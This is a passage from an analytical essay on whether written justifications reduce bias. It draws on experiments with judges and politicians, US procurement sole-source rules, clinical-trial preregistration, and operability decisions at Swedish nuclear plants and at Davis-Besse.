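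Writers also leave out influences other than bias when the rules do not accept them as reasons. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that earlier decisions still affected judges' rulings, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. If a plant's form accepts only engineering arguments, managers will probably leave out the cost of a shutdown even when it changed their decision. Allowing them to record that cost would make the file more accurate, though more uncomfortable to read.

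### Explaining a choice and calculating it

US federal agencies must publish a short statement of the reasons for a new regulation. They must also estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) compared these two requirements in experiments on three biases. The participants were ordinary Americans rather than officials, and the tasks were much simpler than writing a regulation.

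In the experiment on partisanship, 4,679 people considered a highway bill. Support was 29.7 percentage points higher when people read that their own party backed the bill than when they read that the other party did. Asking them to explain their attitude in a few sentences before choosing did not reduce this gap. Other participants first put a dollar value on saving half an hour on a trip, multiplied it by the number of trips the bill would shorten, and subtracted the bill's cost. This reduced the gap to 18.8 points, even though people were free to ignore their result. The reduction seemed to come from attempting the calculation rather than from getting it right.

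The results for the other two biases were less clear:

- Framing. People took more risks with a disease programme when they read about deaths rather than lives saved, although the options were the same. The wording shifted their choices by 28.3 points. Calculation reduced this by 9.5 points, mostly among people who also had to give reasons. The reduction from giving reasons was only 4.4 points, which could be chance.
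- Scope insensitivity. This is the tendency to ignore the size of a benefit. People were almost equally likely to support a crop insurance scheme whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Giving reasons widened the difference in support by 10.1 points, a borderline result, and calculation widened it by 5.3 points, which could be chance.

Chen and Libgober suggest that calculation works better against biases that distort how people evaluate evidence. A free explanation lets people who favour a party write down whatever supports it, while a calculation makes them consider quantities that do not depend on the party, although they can still choose convenient values. For the valve, this is a reason to ask the manager for specific numbers, such as the expected leak rate at full pressure and the rate at which the tank would run dry, because a manager can write "small and stable" without estimating either.

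### Politicians and auditors

Having to justify a judgement can make professionals more biased. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, gave Danish city councillors and members of the public a table of user satisfaction with two providers of care for the elderly. Working out the percentages gave a correct answer, since 83.0% of users were satisfied with one provider and 74.7% with the other. One provider was municipal and the other private, a distinction that Danish politicians have argued over for decades.

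Councillors who did not have to justify their answers identified the better provider 92% of the time when the figures suited their politics best, and 57% of the time when the figures conflicted with their politics most strongly. Other councillors were told before seeing the table that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. They were right 98% of the time when the figures suited their politics and 44% of the time when the figures conflicted with them. The gap in accuracy was 54 percentage points for this group, compared with 35 for the first.

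Among members of the public, the gap instead fell from 51 points to 34. The evidence for this improvement was weak, and it disappeared when the researchers included people who had failed an attention check. The difference between politicians and the public was more reliable.

The councillors knew in advance that they would have to give reasons, which laboratory researchers usually consider an advantage. But they had taken public positions on private provision long before the experiment, so in one sense they were justifying a choice they had already made. The effect appeared among councillors with at least five years in office but not among those elected the year before. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these helped them and local circumstances when they did not. Christensen and Moynihan had not planned this comparison and treat it cautiously, but it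 fits their suggestion that politicians learn on the job to defend a position.

Lack of effort did not seem to be the problem either. In a separate experiment on schools, councillors who had to justify their answer kept the information open for 29.3 seconds, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others, but did not look at any more of it.

Plant managers, like judges, have to apply a standard regardless of their own preferences. But a manager who has told the owner that the plant won't shut down before its planned shutdown is in much the same position as the experienced councillors.

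Auditors may be a closer comparison for the engineers who check the manager's figures, because they test evidence against a standard and document their conclusions. Christensen and Moynihan cite more encouraging findings for this group. Ashton (1990, 1992) found that having to write a justification improved decisions in accounting and auditing, and DeZoort and colleagues (2006) found that it led to more complex and careful analysis. Ashton's result is more important, because the Danish councillors also took more care but became less accurate when the figures conflicted with their views.

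The table below sets out the main experiments by who wrote, when and for whom.

| Experiment | Who wrote | When | For whom | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, robbery case | Chinese judges | Before the verdict, for both options | Researchers | Extra sentence for an irrelevant bribe fell from 1.30 to 0.34 years; uncertain |
| Liu, motorcycle case | Chinese judges | Before or after the verdict | Researchers | 65% followed the law when writing first, 32% when deciding first |
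| Liu, delegation | Someone other than the judge | In place of the judge's own writing | The judge | Bias grew stronger |
| Zenker and colleagues | Swedish professional and lay judges | Before answering, for and against | Researchers, anonymously | Slight improvement among professionals, none among lay judges |
| Chen and Libgober | US adults | Before choosing | Researchers | No effect on partisanship; people may have paid more attention to the size of a benefit |
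| Christensen and Moynihan | Danish councillors | With the answer, after advance warning | An imagined opponent | Effect of political convenience rose from 35 to 54 points |
| Christensen and Moynihan | Danish public | With the answer, after advance warning | An imagined opponent | Effect of political convenience fell from 51 to 34 points; weak evidence |

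## Field tests: procurement officers and preregistered research

The judges in Liu's experiments knew that their rulings would not send anyone to prison, whereas US procurement officers spend real money. In March 2011, some of these officers had to start publishing reasons for a choice they had previously made without explanation. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) used this change to test whether having to give reasons changes what officials do, and found that the requirement substantially increased the share of contracts they opened to competition.

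US agencies normally have to invite competing bids or publish a justification for awarding a contract to a chosen firm without competition (a sole-source contract). Until 2011, they did not have to justify sole-source contracts under the 8(a) programme, which supports small businesses owned by disadvantaged people and groups. Congress ended this exemption for 8(a) contracts above $20 million, apparently because of worries about the programme's growth and possible corruption. Before negotiating with the firm, officials now had to write a justification that described what the agency needed, cited the legal exception they were relying on, and stated that the price would be fair and that a sole-source contract was in the agency's interest. A senior official had to approve it.

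The change makes a good test because Congress did not alter the rules on when an agency could skip competition. An official who wanted to give a $30 million contract to a particular firm had the same legal freedom to do so in 2012 as in 2010, but in 2012 had to explain why.

### Comparing large and small contracts

Competition might have increased after 2011 anyway, for example because budgets shrank. Stiglitz therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the group that the rule affected and subtracts the change in a group that it didn't. In an invented example, agencies awarded 60% of large contracts competitively before the rule and 95% after it, while the share for small contracts rose from 55% to 60%. Large contracts rose by 35 percentage points and small ones by 5, so the estimated effect is 30 points. The method assumes that without the rule, both shares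 would have changed by the same amount.

Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, a draft of the same article, analysed 2,461 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. The simplest comparison suggested that the rule increased competition by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 13, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The estimate rose to 35 points and became more precise (standard error 10) after he allowed for differences between years and agencies. It was 31 points (standard error 8) when he also allowed for details such as where the work took place. He found little sign that large contracts had already begun to diverge a year before the rule.

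### Contracts just below the threshold

Stiglitz also compared contracts just above $20 million with contracts just below it. If nobody can control which side a contract falls on, the two groups should be alike except for the duty to give reasons. In the draft, Stiglitz estimated an effect of about 50 points this way. But in the published article, Stiglitz reports that "sophisticated entities" sorted contracts around the threshold. An official with a weak case for a $20.5 million sole-source contract, for example, could trim it to $19.9 million. This moves an uncompeted contract from the group above the threshold to the group below it and makes the rule look more effective than it was, so the 50-point estimate is unreliable.

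Trimming is less of a problem for the difference-in-differences estimates. The estimates fell by at most a point when Stiglitz left out the 50 contracts within $1 million of the threshold. But this check would miss a $30 million contract that an official had split into two of $15 million.

*DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how defence officials had replaced nine large sole-source contracts. The officials had opened five to competition and replaced the other four mainly with sole-source contracts below $20 million. In one case the Marine Corps gave the same firm two one-year contracts within six months, each worth slightly under $10 million. This may have been innocent, because the Marines needed much less of the training the firm provided. The officer now in charge did not know why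 a predecessor had awarded two contracts instead of one, and a dated record of the decision could have explained it.

GAO also counted six defence sole-source contracts worth between $19 million and $20 million in 2014, and none above $20 million. In 2015 it counted eight and two. This pattern looks like avoidance of the rule but may have other causes. The draft by Stiglitz found a clearer cluster just below $20 million before the rule than after it. Other requirements also begin at $20 million, including a duty to report certain defence awards to Congress, and people like round numbers.

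Stiglitz treats the sorting as further evidence that the duty mattered, since officials would have little reason to avoid a requirement that didn't burden them. But avoidance makes the published reasons a biased sample, because the decisions that officials least wanted to explain are the most likely to be missing. A plant manager could similarly avoid writing a safety justification by classifying a leaking valve as routine maintenance, and fear of liability would make this more tempting.

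### What else could have increased competition

Officials also needed a senior colleague's signature, which may have deterred them more than the writing did. Some told GAO that the justification was "not that hard to write" but discouraged sole-source awards because other people had to be willing to review and sign it. Others said they would still award a large sole-source contract if only one firm could do the work. The study cannot separate the effects of writing, approval and publication.

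Officials could also avoid the paperwork by inviting bids, so the rule made one option more work than the other. They may have chosen competition without thinking any harder about it. If plant managers had to write reasons only for keeping a reactor running, the form might also make them shut it down more often. A form required for either choice would not have this effect, so it could change their decisions only by improving their thinking.

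Other pressures were already reducing sole-source awards. The Defense Department made 50 large ones in 2008 and, according to GAO's *Contract Management* (2014), 27 in 2009, before Congress had passed the new law. In January 2011, two months before the rule took effect, a senior Army official told staff to treat large sole-source awards to firms owned by Alaska Native corporations as exceptional. Subtracting the trend in small contracts removes the effect of pressures that affected all contracts equally, but not the effect of this instruction, which was aimed at large ones.

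GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2012) examined all 14 contracts that needed the new justification in roughly the first year and found it in only three. In the other cases, officials were unaware of the requirement or confused by it. The number of large sole-source awards still fell sharply in 2011. The rule cannot have deterred officials who had not heard of it, but those who had may have switched to competition, and their contracts would then not be among the 14.

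The Defense Department later raised its threshold, which provides a rough test of what happens when the duty is lifted for most contracts. From 17 March 2020, its officials had to justify sole-source 8(a) contracts only above $100 million. GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2022) counted 105 sole-source contracts worth more than $22 million in the following year and a half, compared with 54 in the previous four and a half years. An increase would be expected if the duty had been holding officials back. But the number had been growing since 2016, while the duty was still in force, and the pandemic began in the same month that the threshold changed. No sole-source contract had exceeded $100 million since 2016, so the absence of any among the 105 is not evidence that officials were avoiding the new threshold.

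The duty probably increased competition, since large and small contracts began to diverge at about the right time, and the gap was large. I am less confident about the exact size of the effect, and even less confident that writing alone produced it.

### Fewer contracts and different winners

The rule seems to have had drawbacks too. Stiglitz's draft estimates that agencies awarded roughly half as many large contracts after the rule as the trend in small ones would predict. Some of the missing contracts may have been favours that nobody could defend in public, and others may have been worthwhile purchases that officials abandoned or divided up. The data are not enough to tell the two apart.

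The mix of winning firms also changed. The share of large contracts going to firms owned by Native American tribes and similar groups fell by about 35 percentage points relative to small contracts, while the share going to firms based around Washington, DC, rose by 21 points. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms may have easier access to lawyers who know how to handle such requirements. Another possibility is that tribal firms had held more of the contracts that were hard to justify.

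It is also unclear how much better the competed contracts were. In one case, six firms bid for an Army contract that had previously been awarded without competition, and GAO found that the new contract cost about $7 million a year less than the last one. But Stiglitz measured whether officials held a competition, not whether the government got better work or a lower price. In a nuclear plant, this would be like knowing that managers shut down more often but not whether this had prevented any accidents.

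### Naming the test before seeing the result

Preregistration tests whether written records can achieve their other main aim, which is to stop people from adjusting their account after they know the result. A researcher who preregisters a trial enters its plan in a public registry, including the primary outcome, which is the measure that will be used to judge whether the treatment worked.

Choosing the main measure in advance matters because a trial usually measures many things. With the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect, good or bad, on any one measure. If the researchers test ten independent measures, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The measures in a real trial are related, so the chance is usually lower, but researchers who choose the main measure afterwards can still find apparent success by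 luck.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been in the public registry before publication.

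Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate. The earlier researchers had that opportunity, and seven of their 30 papers did not identify a primary outcome, but this does not prove that they chose their measures in this way.

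### Why the trials may have changed anyway

Every trial published before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that time. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim registration caused the decline. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to add a benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

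They considered other explanations and found them less convincing. Later trials used placebos slightly more often (64%, against 60% earlier), so in that respect the drugs were not being compared with tougher alternatives. Industry helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, and commercial influence would normally favour positive results. Researchers published most trials of this size whatever the result, so few failures from the earlier period are likely to be missing.

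The trials' primary outcomes also changed. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an indirect primary outcome, such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. It is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. But the decline remains among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By a rough count, 7 of 14 such trials reported a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so the change in outcomes cannot explain most of the decline.

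The timing of registration is a more awkward problem. Kaplan and Irvin classified a trial as preregistered if it was in the registry before publication, which could be years after the trial had started. Funding for 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers cannot have registered them at the outset. They may well have fixed the primary outcome in an earlier private plan, but the public date shows only that they declared it before publication, not before anyone had seen any data.

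### When reviewers judge the plan first

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

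Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that registered reports reduce the selective publication of successes, the number of false positives, or both. The format removes a strong motive for researchers to adjust their account, because journals will publish their work even if the hypothesis fails. However, researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may do so for riskier ideas or to check findings they already doubt. Some of the 52-point gap could therefore reflect differences in the hypotheses tested.

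The format also combines a dated plan with outside criticism and a promise of publication, so the gap is not due to the plan alone. A plant that wanted a similar system would need an independent engineer to challenge the manager's reasons before the decision, and would have to avoid penalising the manager for a result that those reasons had honestly acknowledged was possible.

### Departures from the plan

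Researchers can still change a study after registering its plan. They may recruit fewer patients than they expected, or discover that a measuring device does not work, and sticking to the plan could then make the study worse. Good practice is to report the change and explain it. Undisclosed changes are harmful because they mislead readers. For example, if researchers make a secondary measure the main one without saying so, readers will think a test chosen afterwards was chosen in advance.

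Someone has to compare the paper with the registry to find a departure from the registered plan. Kaplan and Irvin's 57% and 8% figures come from grouping trials by whether they were registered, not by whether the published outcome matched the registered one, so some researchers may still have departed from their plans.

Procurement had the same weakness. The Small Business Administration, which runs the 8(a) programme, was not allowed to accept a large sole-source contract without a justification, but GAO found in 2012 that it had no process for checking that one existed. In 2015, a $24 million Marine Corps contract still passed several levels of review, including review by lawyers, without anyone noticing that the justification was missing.

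### Comparing a trial plan with a safety rationale

Readers can check a trial plan against the later paper because both should concern the same measure. If the plan specifies deaths within five years and the paper emphasises blood pressure, readers can see the switch. A safety rationale is usually a claim about risk, which a single outcome can barely test. If the manager with the leaking valve shuts the plant down, nobody finds out whether the valve would have held. If the plant keeps running and the valve holds, the risk may have been negligible or the manager may have been lucky.

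Even a long record without failures is only modest evidence that a plant's managers had sound reasons for their decisions. If a plant makes 100 similar decisions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failure, it has a 37% chance of getting through all of them without a failure. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per decision, that rises to 90%. By contrast, one large trial can show fairly clearly that a drug did not do what its makers hoped.

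A trial also has a comparison group, which shows what happened to similar patients without the treatment. A plant that keeps running has no identical plant that shut down the same day to compare it with. Procurement falls between the two. When the Air Force opened a contract to competition after ten years with one firm, seven firms made offers, according to GAO. If an official had previously written that only one firm could do the work, those offers would have suggested that the claim was wrong, or at least out of date.

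Some parts of a safety record do work like a trial plan. If the leak passes the manager's limit of 1 litre a minute and the plant keeps running, an inspector can see the departure without estimating the risk of an accident. The manager may have a good reason, such as a new test showing that the valve is stronger than expected, but the inspector will know to ask for it.

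## How nuclear plants decide whether to keep running, and what they write down

The manager with the leaking valve decides alone, but at a real plant several people judge the same fault in turn, and most of them have to write something down. In the early 2000s, every Swedish nuclear plant had an incident in which managers took a long time to decide to shut down. The regulator, then called the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, commissioned two studies of operability decisions because of these incidents and because it worried that a newly deregulated electricity market would put pressure on safety.

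Kecklund and Petterson (2008) wrote two reports titled *Driftklarhetsbeslut i kärnkraftanläggningar* ("Operability decisions at nuclear plants"). The first covers the Ringhals plant, and the second covers Oskarshamn and Forsmark. At each plant, Kecklund and Petterson read the company's instructions, interviewed decision-makers (13 at Oskarshamn and 12 at Forsmark) and reconstructed a few real decisions from minutes, reports and further interviews.

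The plants helped choose some of those decisions, so the decisions may not be typical. All the interviewees said that safety always comes first, but people would be expected to say this in a study for the regulator. Their descriptions of who decides what, and where they write it down, are more informative.

### From a defect to a signed judgement

A fault may first show up as an alarm, a failed test, a surprising calculation or an electrician's remark about a warm cable. The shift manager checks it against the technical specifications, which set the limits within which the reactor may run. The judgement is usually easy when the specifications give a clear limit. If the equipment doesn't meet that limit, the shift manager declares it inoperable, and the specifications normally allow a fixed time to repair it before the reactor must shut down.

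At Oskarshamn, that judgement was the first of several. The plant manager, who was in charge of one reactor, reviewed it at a meeting the next weekday morning. If the fault needed more work, the plant manager appointed an engineer to investigate and made a decision at a separate meeting about that fault alone. A production manager responsible for all three reactors then reviewed the week's decisions. The safety department checked whether the plant had described the fault clearly and supported its conclusions, but made no operating decisions.

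One fault could therefore leave six written traces:

| Record | Whose judgement | When |
|---|---|---|
| Station log | Shift manager | During the shift |
| Form for more serious events | Shift manager | Straight after the event |
| Minutes of the daily meeting | Plant manager | Every weekday at 07:40 |
| Minutes of a meeting on one fault | Plant manager | After an investigation, and always before a restart |
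| Minutes of the weekly meeting | Production manager | Usually on Friday |
| Safety review | Safety department | After the managers had decided |

Before a meeting on a single fault, the engineer was supposed to send out draft minutes. The suggested headings included the sequence of events, the shift manager's assessment, the root cause, the relevant requirements and the permitted repair time. This gave people written evidence they could challenge before the decision. But the last heading was "decision", so a draft could already contain a conclusion. The list had no heading for rejected options or dissent.

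The process can be quick. In March 2007, engineers at Oskarshamn finished a report showing that instruments were misreading the flow in the reactor's main cooling circuits, so an automatic shutdown might not start at the expected limit. Managers held an extra meeting the same day and concluded in about an hour that the reactor had to be brought to hot shutdown. Another meeting was held eighteen days later to review the causes and consequences.

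Kecklund and Petterson attributed the speed to clear requirements, clear reference values and experts who could interpret the figures immediately. But the fault had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had routinely checked the instruments' correction factors, and good records of decisions can't help with a fault until someone finds it.

### What US rules require in writing

US rules let a plant screen a fault without writing down its reasons, but they are stricter about changes to the plant or its procedures. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make such a change without first asking the NRC if it passes eight tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers. The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need a licence amendment.

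Whether the plant may keep running with the leaking valve is a question of operability. If crews fitted a temporary clamp to slow the leak, the manager might also need a 50.59 evaluation for the clamp. There the manager would explain why the plant did not need permission, not why the clamp was the best choice. The manager could document the clamp thoroughly without explaining why the plant did not shut down instead.

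### What industry guidance adds

Oskarshamn staff described the operational decision-making principles of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, as a sequence: keep to the facts, evaluate the options, decide, write the decision down, carry it out and follow it up. Forsmark had turned the principles into a checklist. Managers were to set a deadline for the decision early, state what it should achieve, and set out the risks and technical consequences of each option. The company also recommended keeping a diary of actions and consultations while the decision was being made.

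If the outgoing and incoming shift supervisors disagreed about a safety matter at the handover, Forsmark's rules also required them to note the disagreement in the operations journal and report it to management. This preserves a second opinion with fairly little extra work, because the incoming supervisor has to take over the plant anyway.

Another Forsmark instruction told the decision-maker, when time allowed, to describe the problem and ask colleagues for suggestions without first revealing a preference. In the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, people shifted towards their audience's views when they knew them, so a manager who follows this instruction should hear more of what colleagues really think. If the manager writes down their suggestions at the time, the file will also show which options people raised independently.

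One plant manager at Oskarshamn devised a method without instruction. Before the meeting, the manager drew up a table of what was known, then defined three options (the two extremes and one in between) and listed the consequences, advantages and disadvantages of each. Those at the meeting could then spend their time comparing the options instead of working out what they were. This table is the closest thing in the Swedish studies to the 07:30 entry in the valve example, but it was one person's habit. Some interviewees thought the company's rules should perhaps include something like it.

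The International Atomic Energy Agency's framework (IAEA, 2020) describes a risk-informed process for decisions on any issue that affects nuclear safety, drawing on practice in several countries.

A plant can have a checklist without its staff using it. At Ringhals, Kecklund and Petterson found that the company's procedures gave little support for analysing a problem and more for restarting the plant once staff knew the cause and the remedy. Staff also used the restart procedures more. Managers therefore had the least help during analysis, when written options would have been most useful.

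### Cases that the rules do not settle

Staff can easily judge a valve that has failed, but one that still opens and moves stiffly is much harder to judge because the specifications may contain no number for stiffness. Kecklund and Petterson call these grey-zone events, and Oskarshamn interviewees estimated that there were about ten a year. A general clause in the Swedish specifications required staff to keep the plant in a safe state, or bring it to one, whenever the situation was unclear. One interviewee described this as treating anything not clearly white as black.

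In practice, staff often passed unclear cases up to senior managers. This is reasonable, since senior managers can call on more specialists and someone on a night shift may not be able to reach the right one. But at Ringhals and Forsmark, hard cases could go up a level without anyone at the lower level making a decision. The first written judgement might then come from someone further from the equipment, and the file would not show what the shift had concluded.

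Passing cases upwards also affects how often staff think such cases occur. Shift managers and lower-level managers at Ringhals said grey-zone events were unusual. Kecklund and Petterson suggest this was probably because someone else was handling them. A regulator who asked only the shift managers how often the rules don't settle what to do would get too low a figure.

Even a cautious response can leave a gap in the record. At Oskarshamn, a shift manager might treat equipment as inoperable and repair it without clearly classifying it. Someone had to work out afterwards whether the plant had been operable during the repair, and whether it had to report the fault to the regulator. By then the repair had succeeded, which invites hindsight bias. A one-line log entry classifying the equipment at the start of the repair would have avoided the problem.

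### Advice and review

Forsmark's rules distinguished between consultation and review. In a consultation, a manager discusses a problem to get advice. In a review, the manager has already written down a decision, and a more senior manager reads it and its basis, then confirms or rejects it.

The line between the two was often unclear in practice. Shift supervisors at Forsmark regularly rang their managers to check their thinking, and people made many small judgements together before the main one. Kecklund and Petterson found that staff varied in whether they took a clear position before handing a question to the next level. The owner, Vattenfall, wanted the people who prepared a question to be independent of the person who reviewed it. It explained this in training but had not put it in the written standard.

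Suppose a shift supervisor calls a manager at 02:00, they agree that a pump is operable, and the manager confirms the decision in the morning. The call may well have improved the decision, and it would be foolish to discourage such calls. But although the file contains two names, the manager's confirmation is not an independent check, because the manager had already agreed on the phone. Someone who reads the file later can only discover this if someone noted the call in it.

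Oskarshamn had a clearer system, introduced in 2004 after an incident in 2003 in which a reactor's temperature changed faster than the rules allowed. Before that, plant managers had made more decisions on their own, and nobody was required to review them. The managers were irritated at first when colleagues commented on their decisions, but later came to value the comments. Interviewees said they were sharper when they knew others would review their decisions, because nobody wanted to be caught making a mistake.

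This fits the laboratory finding that people think harder when they expect to justify a choice, but the evidence rests on what managers remembered and felt. Oskarshamn changed its meetings, paperwork and review system together, and the serious incident at Forsmark in 2006 then changed attitudes throughout the industry. Interviewees also said that decisions had become more cautious, which Kecklund and Petterson attribute to the incidents. Neither study was designed to compare decisions made with and without a written rationale, so they cannot show how much the writing contributed.

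### The first plausible explanation

In 2002, the Barsebäck plant had odd, fluctuating readings for the flow of feedwater, the water that a reactor turns into steam. Staff first blamed a problem they had seen before. After several months, the cause turned out to be a broken mixer that was blocking the flow.

A smaller case of the same kind occurred at Oskarshamn. Staff measured an unusually high temperature in a diesel generator room and attributed it to the hot weather. Hot weather should have heated the other diesel rooms too, but nobody checked them immediately. When someone did, the cause turned out to be a faulty damper. The specifications already required staff to examine duplicate equipment when a fault appeared, so they followed the rule, but late.

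Kecklund and Petterson draw on research suggesting that people usually make a quick preliminary choice and then look for reasons to prefer it. That research is consistent with the libel experiment by Simon and colleagues, in which people's assessments shifted toward one side before they gave a verdict. Writing down a reason does not by itself prevent this. "Room hot because of the weather" would have been a prompt, honest and dated log entry, but it would have needed a second line listing other possible causes of the heat and how to tell them apart.

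According to a reconstruction of a case from 2003, engineers at Oskarshamn drafted an analysis that identified fire-safety weaknesses at one of the reactors. The head of the analysis department wrote "draft" on the cover in red pen and sent the plant manager a paper copy, because e-mails tended to get lost among the others. The plant manager was new and overworked, and probably passed the report on without reading it. The plant dealt with the weaknesses only after the regulator's inspectors heard about them on a visit and asked.

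The plant manager later explained that the report had not been through quality checks and that it would have been wrong to decide on that basis. This is a reasonable principle for the evidence behind a safety decision, but here it meant that a warning was not acted on until it had passed those checks. One interviewee at Forsmark took the opposite view, preferring a half-finished report that might be a false alarm to a perfect one that arrives too late. I think a simple fix would be to require someone to log a possible problem when a draft report describes one, and to keep the quality checks for the evidence used to close the case.

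The staff's next steps look a lot like bolstering. According to Kecklund and Petterson, they tried to find support for the view that the plant was operable. They decided several times that it could keep running without immediate measures, and it took outside pressure for them to conclude that some were needed. Nobody raised the possibility that the weaknesses were signs of a wider problem with fire safety. A file of these decisions would have been long, and each decision might have looked sensible alone. Unless the form had asked for other explanations, it would have been hard for a reader to notice that nobody had considered a wider problem.

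### Deciding in advance when to stop

Some faults get worse so gradually that no single day seems to require a decision. Forsmark interviewees said it was tempting to wait because they would know more tomorrow or next week, and that it was hard to notice when they were doing this. Several dealt with this by setting a limit.

Jan Hayes, a safety researcher, describes the same practice among operational managers in *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations* (2013) and calls it drawing "a line in the sand". The managers decide in advance at what point they will stop. This separates the question of how much deterioration is acceptable from whether today's reading is close enough to tolerate, which are easy to confuse late at night.

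The repair times in a plant's specifications can help staff decide whether to keep running. In one example from Forsmark, staff had seven days to establish whether the plant was operable, but they were supposed to shut down immediately if they learned sooner that the situation would not improve. Without that second condition, staff could treat a time limit meant to protect safety as permission to run for the full week.

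A manager can easily change or misremember a limit kept only in their head. Writing the number down makes both less likely and lets a colleague on the next shift enforce it.

A written limit works only for something that staff can measure and that gives some warning. A limit on the leak rate protects against a leak that grows slowly, but not against a valve that bursts. A limit can also falsely reassure staff if the manager picked it because it was well above the current reading, so the file should explain where the limit came from.

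### Who the reasons are for

Oskarshamn staff gave two main purposes for writing their reasons down. The first was to show what the shift manager knew at the time, in case later information supported a different decision. The form for more serious events also recorded what the shift manager did not know. The second was to let others examine the decision, which interviewees thought especially important when the rules were unclear.

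The written record was still incomplete. Safety staff attended meetings partly because the minutes left things out, so they reviewed decisions partly on the basis of what they had heard there. They also complained that reports often reached them far too late, sometimes the day before the plant had to send them to the regulator. With so little time, a reviewer can correct the wording of a justification but has little chance of changing the decision.

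Because of media attention, managers also increasingly had to explain their decisions to members of the public without technical knowledge, and Kecklund and Petterson describe a growing need to be ready to defend the reasons publicly. This could encourage managers to reconsider a choice they would struggle to explain, but it could also push them towards whatever is easiest to explain, as the duty to give reasons may have done with US procurement officers.

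After the Forsmark incident in 2006, a plant manager at Oskarshamn decided that one of the reactors there could keep running. The chief executive overruled the decision and shut the reactor down, even though, according to the interviews, its safety was not affected. The shutdown was meant to protect the company's reputation, because the public would have found it hard to believe that the reactor was safe. A file containing only engineering arguments would have supported running the reactor and would not have explained why it was shut down.

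## How a nuclear regulator recorded its reasons: Davis-Besse and Palo Verde

In 2001 staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, wrote a detailed case for shutting down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year. Their managers let the plant run seven weeks longer and did not issue a written explanation until a year later. By then the plant's owner had found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel.

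### From a deadline to a compromise

In reactors like Davis-Besse, the control rods pass through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid of the reactor vessel. In spring 2001, a plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several of its nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off and let cooling water escape through the opening. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar plants either to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or to explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting them meant shutting down the reactor.

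GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) gives most of the dates:

- September 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff tested this against five safety principles from the agency's guidance on licence changes. They concluded that the plant met the inspection rules but not the other four principles, which concern layers of protection, safety margins, added risk and monitoring.
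- November 2001. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners. Late in the month, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke.
- 4 December 2001. The NRC formally accepted the offer and dropped the order.
- 7 March 2002. With the plant shut down, FirstEnergy discovered that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held in the water.
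- 3 December 2002. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written assessment of why the delay had been acceptable.

The NRC had promised this assessment "in the near future" when it accepted the offer. It wrote the assessment only after its own task force on the incident pointed out that it was missing.

The 31 December deadline also had a weak basis. According to the NRC's Inspector General, staff had chosen it because it gave owners five months to plan a shutdown. When staff had to explain why it was any safer than 1 January, they could not, although giving owners enough time to prepare might have been a good explanation for the date.

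### An undocumented meeting

The NRC's guidance already required staff to document important meetings and the basis for decisions, including oral ones, in enough detail for outside agencies to give them "proper scrutiny". GAO found no record of the meeting at which the NRC decided to let Davis-Besse run past December. It also found no sign that staff had discussed how FirstEnergy's offer changed their view of the five principles. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

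GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, described the meeting two years later, presumably from interviews. Brian Sheron, the NRC manager who had called the meeting, asked the staff whether they could accept an extension to 16 February. Three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did.

The two questions place the burden of proof differently, so an engineer who thinks the data are too limited to judge can answer no to both. The NRC later described the result as unanimous agreement that there was no significant safety concern, which is accurate only for the answers to the second question. Minutes with one line for each objection would have preserved the difference.

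### Two sets of answers to the same questions

Slides, e-mails and status reports from the time do survive. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a report by critics of the NRC, quotes many of them, including slides that staff showed to the commissioners' assistants on 30 November 2001, just after the managers had settled on the compromise. The table compares those slides with the December 2002 assessment, as NRC (2004) summarised it in a reply to GAO.

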